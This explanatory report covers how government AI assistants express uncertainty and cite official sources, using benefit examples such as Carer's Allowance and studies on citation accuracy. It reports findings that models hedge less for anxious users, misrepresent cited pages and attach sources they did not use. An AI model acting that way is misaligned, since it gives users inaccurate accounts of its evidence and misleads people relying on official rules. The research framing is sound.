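If an assistant adds "this may be wrong" to every answer, people may stop reading the warning. Even if they keep reading it, it doesn't help them tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If it puts a warning on all 1,000, the reader knows only that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it puts a warning on only 150, including 60 of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 40% chance of being wrong, and an answer without one has a chance of about 5%.

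A selective warning therefore helps people decide where to spend their time, but only if the system can rank its answers well. In this example, it would also discourage people from trusting 90 correct answers, and the 40 errors without a warning might look safer than before. An assistant with an AUC near 0.5 would be better without selective warnings.

By default, models tend to express too little doubt. Research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that they use few hedges because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. They were also less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A carer frightened of a large debt might then get less information about the risk than someone asking out of curiosity.

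A warning is also harder to ignore if it contains information. "If your pension is your only income, no" gives the pensioner something to check, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer and every reader. The pension condition comes from the official rule, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of confidence. The objection is weakest for statistics. Every early jobs estimate needs its interval and provisional label, however often people see them, because without them a reader can't tell whether a gain of 147,000 is clearly different from no gain.

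## Citing official sources and checking the citations

A citation lets a reader check an answer without relying on the system's confidence in it. A carer who asks about the earnings limit can open the linked page and read the rule. This works only if the page exists, supports the answer and is up to date, and if the carer opens it.

### How a citation gets into an answer

The simplest way to cite sources is to have the model write the citations as part of its answer. It might end a sentence with the number of a retrieved passage or give a full web address. The model generates these citations like the rest of the answer, so it can cite the wrong passage or make up an address.

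Alternatively, the system can write the answer first and then look for a passage to attach to each sentence. This can supply sources for sentences that would otherwise have none, but those passages may have had no part in producing the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four sets of questions. Attaching sources afterwards covered more of each answer, while citing during writing was more precise but slower. With both approaches, the quality of the citations depended mainly on the search.

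Software can prevent invented web addresses by inserting the links itself. Every passage in the search index has a record that includes its address. The model writes only the record's identifier, and the software replaces it with the stored link or rejects it if no such record exists. This guarantees that the address came from the index, but the model can still attach a real page to the wrong sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more exact version from Anthropic, which returns the position of the cited characters in the source document.

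A link can also appear outside the generated answer. According to the States United Democracy Center, Claude shows a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service, when people ask about elections. The banner leads to useful information whatever the model writes, but it doesn't give a source for any particular sentence in the answer.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision measures how well the citations support the sentences they accompany. Citation recall measures how much of the answer has support. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, score a citation 1 if the passage supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. With one citation per sentence at most, the formulas are:

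citation precision = total score ÷ number of citations

citation recall = total score ÷ number of sentences

Here is an invented answer about Carer's Allowance.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Carer's Allowance is for people who care for someone for at least 35 hours a week. | Eligibility rules, which state this | 1 |
| You can't get it if you earn more than £204 a week. | Earnings rules, which set the limit at £204 after deductions | 0.5 |
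| Paid care can count as a deduction. | Instructions for applying, which don't mention deductions | 0 |
| You can apply online. | None | 0 |

The total is 1.5, so precision is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50%, and recall is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 37.5%. The third sentence is true, but a reader who follows its link can't confirm it.

Neither measure detects omissions, nor does the F1@K score described earlier. An answer with only the first sentence would score 100% on both measures, even if the carer had asked about earnings.

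### Four ways a citation can fail

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | A plausible GOV.UK address that nobody ever published | Opening the link |
| The page does not support the claim | The application page, cited for the earnings limit | Comparing the claim with the page |
| The page supports the claim, but the model did not use it | The model recalls £204 from training and then attaches the earnings page | An experiment on the model |
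| The page supports the claim but is out of date | Last year's page, which gives £196 | The date, or the current page |

Links to missing pages are the easiest citation errors to count. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the links that ten systems from 2025 or earlier gave in answer to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that test, the systems had invented 3% to 13% of their links. The true figures could be lower, because the archive never saved some real pages.

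This fault is also the easiest to fix. The researchers gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept giving addresses the tool had rejected, which left 7.5% of its links dead. A public service would do better to have software delete dead links than to ask a model to do it.

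### Working links that do not support the answer

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported the facts attributed to them in only 39% to 77% of cases.

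The strict marking probably lowered the scores, because a citation at the end of a passage also had to support any uncited sentences before it. The reports also required much more searching than most questions about a benefit would. When the researchers limited GPT-5.4 to two tool uses, 79% of its cited claims passed, compared with 17% when they allowed 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. An assistant that needs only one or two official pages should therefore do better than the headline range suggests.

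Choosing a good source and reporting it accurately seem to be separate skills. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from online forums and checked 761,495 citations. It found that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page and 27.1% used an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources in 8% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42%, while Claude Haiku used unsuitable sources in 30% and misrepresented the page in 12%. A government assistant that searches only official guidance avoids most unsuitable sources, but it can still misreport what the guidance says.

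A correct answer may also lack support from the pages it links to. The AI company Oumi analysed Google's AI search summaries for The New York Times, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi used 4,326 searches, probably taken from the SimpleQA test, which has exactly that many questions. Accuracy rose from 85% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

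### Links to government pages

In *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cite the government body responsible for a question. They wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions from 576 official pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, and gave ten models the same web search. On an average question, 63% to 71% of a model's links led to a government site with authority over the matter. For questions about federal rules, the researchers accepted only federal sites, so a state page that explained the rule correctly did not count.

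This score depends only on which site is cited, so a link to a tax authority's home page would count even if the answer was somewhere else. That may be why the score was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini was in the better group for citing official sites but answered only 57% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the worse group but had the best accuracy, at 78%.

Most wrong answers came from the models not having the right page. On average, the models had not searched at all in 35% of their failures, and had searched without finding the right page in another 38%. When the researchers gave them the right page and asked again, fewer than 5% of the failed questions still got a wrong answer. Each question had its whole answer on one page, though, so questions that combine several rules would probably be harder to fix this way.

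In early 2026, States United researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search about voting in three states. They found no factual errors in that round, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39.4% of its replies. It did so in 88.2% of replies to questions about the nearest polling place, which it could not work out without an address, and in 33.6% of all other replies. ChatGPT seems to have referred voters to the official site mainly when it could not answer by itself.

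Across both services, state and local governments accounted for 41.5% of the 3,481 links and Wikipedia for 12.3%. During the study, Google often replaced its written summaries with lists of links. The researchers scored these lists at zero for directing voters to the official site. The lists contained between one and two state government links on average, but a voter would have had to pick the right link out of nearly ten.

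An official link can also be too general. The Government of Canada (2025) has tested AI Answers, an assistant that uses only federal websites and puts a link under each reply, headed "Check your answer and take the next step". Evaluators rated 96.7% of a sample of replies from its third trial as accurate. The improvement they requested most often was for links to lead to the exact page the person needed instead of a topic page. Someone who has to search a topic page for one sentence about deductions may well give up.

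### Sources that the model did not use

A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree with it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports it in up to 57% of citations in an early experiment.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more carefully controlled version on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

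1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence.
2. The researchers copied four words from a sentence in the answer and added them to a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the citation had moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

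Citations moved in about 13% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other developers had trained with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a source, but it does not measure how often the model did not use its sources in the original answers. Large commercial models may behave differently.

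If the attached page supports the claim, the reader can still use it to check the answer, so this fault does little immediate harm. It becomes dangerous when the rule changes, because a model trained on last year's limit of £196 might give that figure and attach the current page, where the limit is £204. A public body can test for this by changing a figure in a copy of the page and seeing whether the answer changes too.

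### Sources that are out of date

An outdated page can pass every check of whether a source supports an answer, as the old Office for National Statistics page on growth in 1973 would have done. A resident in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) had a related problem with a city chatbot. The procedure for getting a business licence had changed in recent years, but the chatbot linked to general information about licences instead of the new procedure and forms.

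Software can exclude old pages if the publisher marks them as withdrawn or replaced, but somebody has to notice them first. Checking an assistant's answers can help people find them. During the Canadian trial, the employment department discovered that its own site had outdated instructions for submitting forms.

### Automatic support checking

A system can check its citations before it shows an answer. As in the claim-by-claim scoring described earlier, a language model splits the answer into claims and judges whether the cited passage supports all, part or none of each claim. The system then removes, rewrites or flags the claims that fail.

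Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is the least reliable part of checking citations. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs, each made up of a sentence and its cited passage, and the two gave the same label in 56% of cases. The humans labeled 2,338 pairs as having no support, and GPT-4o labeled only 1,211 that way. If the humans were right, GPT-4o missed at least 48% of the citations that offered no support. On another 4,165 pairs, the humans saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%, but some of them may have just accepted its label.

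The human labels were not fully reliable either. Another person rechecked 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, though not closely with either. In the study by Seo and colleagues, by contrast, an even smaller model agreed well with a majority of three people. Most citations in that study were either fully supported or not supported at all, which makes judging easier. Official rules often lead to partly supported claims, which are harder to judge, such as one that gives the right limit but leaves out "after deductions".

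Using one model to grade another adds a further problem, because some models grade more leniently than others. In *RADAR*, a World Bank study of 166 countries (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), Gemini and DeepSeek scored the same 6,594 chatbot replies about public services. Gemini's scores were about 1.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the two scores were within one point of each other on only 48% of replies. Yet the two models ranked the countries almost identically. Averages over many replies can therefore be useful even when individual judgements are poor, but a check that deletes sentences needs each judgement to be right. The grading model may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reply, so no model graded its own replies in *RADAR*.

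Deleting every claim that fails a citation check can do harm. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 lack support. A checker catches 150 of the 200 but also wrongly rejects 80 of the 800 sound claims. Deleting everything it rejects cuts the unsupported share from 20% to 6.5%, but some of the 80 sound claims may be conditions that the rest of an answer depends on. If the checker removes "unless you can deduct the cost of paid care", a correct answer to a carer who earns £220 becomes wrong. It is safer to have the model rewrite the whole answer, run the checker again, and show only the link if the second attempt also fails.

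### Whether readers open the links

Few people seem to check the sources an AI answer cites. Jordan and colleagues cite Pew Research Center figures on Americans' Google searches. People clicked through to a website from 15% of ordinary results pages, but from 8% of those with an AI summary. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. People with money at stake may check more often. Participants in the medical experiment described earlier also checked more often, but that study asked them to judge the answers.

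Citations can make people trust an answer more even when they don't support it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Checking may have exposed bad links, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

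In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), each participant rated seven answers, three of which contained a bad link. Across 5,495 ratings, bad links had no detectable effect on people's trust in an answer or their willingness to share it. Most of the bad links were broken, which a reader could discover only by clicking. The result for links to irrelevant pages was less certain because only two of the seven answers could contain one.

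The Government Digital Service reported that participants in GOV.UK Chat's pilots appreciated the features for checking answers at the source, but this doesn't show how often they used the features. The Canadian team noticed that some people did not appear to scroll down far enough to see the assistant's clarifying questions, and users could miss a link below the answer in the same way.

Looking things up does help. Liu and colleagues had five volunteers answer 150 of the study's questions using an ordinary search engine, with no time limit. The volunteers averaged 93%, compared with 77% for the best model on the same questions. Links also let officials, journalists and charities check a sample of answers and report errors. But a service can't rely on each reader to catch errors in their own answers.

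### Putting the evidence in the answer

If people won't open the page, the assistant can quote the sentence that contains the rule. Software can then confirm that the words appear in the source without a second model. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 models do this. They asked the models 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and instructed them to support every claim with an exact quote. A language model then judged whether the quote supported the whole claim.

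The last column shows the result after the researchers searched the same material for better quotes.

| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Quote fully supports claim | After search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

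Claude Opus 5 almost always quoted accurately, but only 37% of its claims had a quote that supported every detail. Better quotes existed for most of the rest, so the model had usually quoted too little text rather than made an unfounded claim. With a benefit rule, for example, a quote that stops at "£204 a week" could be exact but leave out the deductions. Zhang and colleagues also counted quotes with an ellipsis in the middle as exact, although the ellipsis could hide an "unless". A public service could avoid both problems by having software display the complete sentence or paragraph around the text the model selects.

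Showing the year a rule covers, as in "Limit for 2026/27", would help carers spot outdated pages. "Updated in November 2026" shows only that someone edited the page, perhaps to fix a spelling mistake. Neither date would have exposed the faulty guidance on averaging earnings.

As with the reply to the pensioner, the condition should come before the conclusion. A reply to the carer who earns £220 could begin: "It depends on your deductions. For 2026/27, you can earn up to £204 a week after deductions such as some paid care." It would then give the official sentence and a link to the exact page. The carer could spot the missing fact without opening the link. None of these studies tested whether this layout helps the public catch errors, but a department could test this by showing people right and wrong answers in both forms and comparing their decisions.
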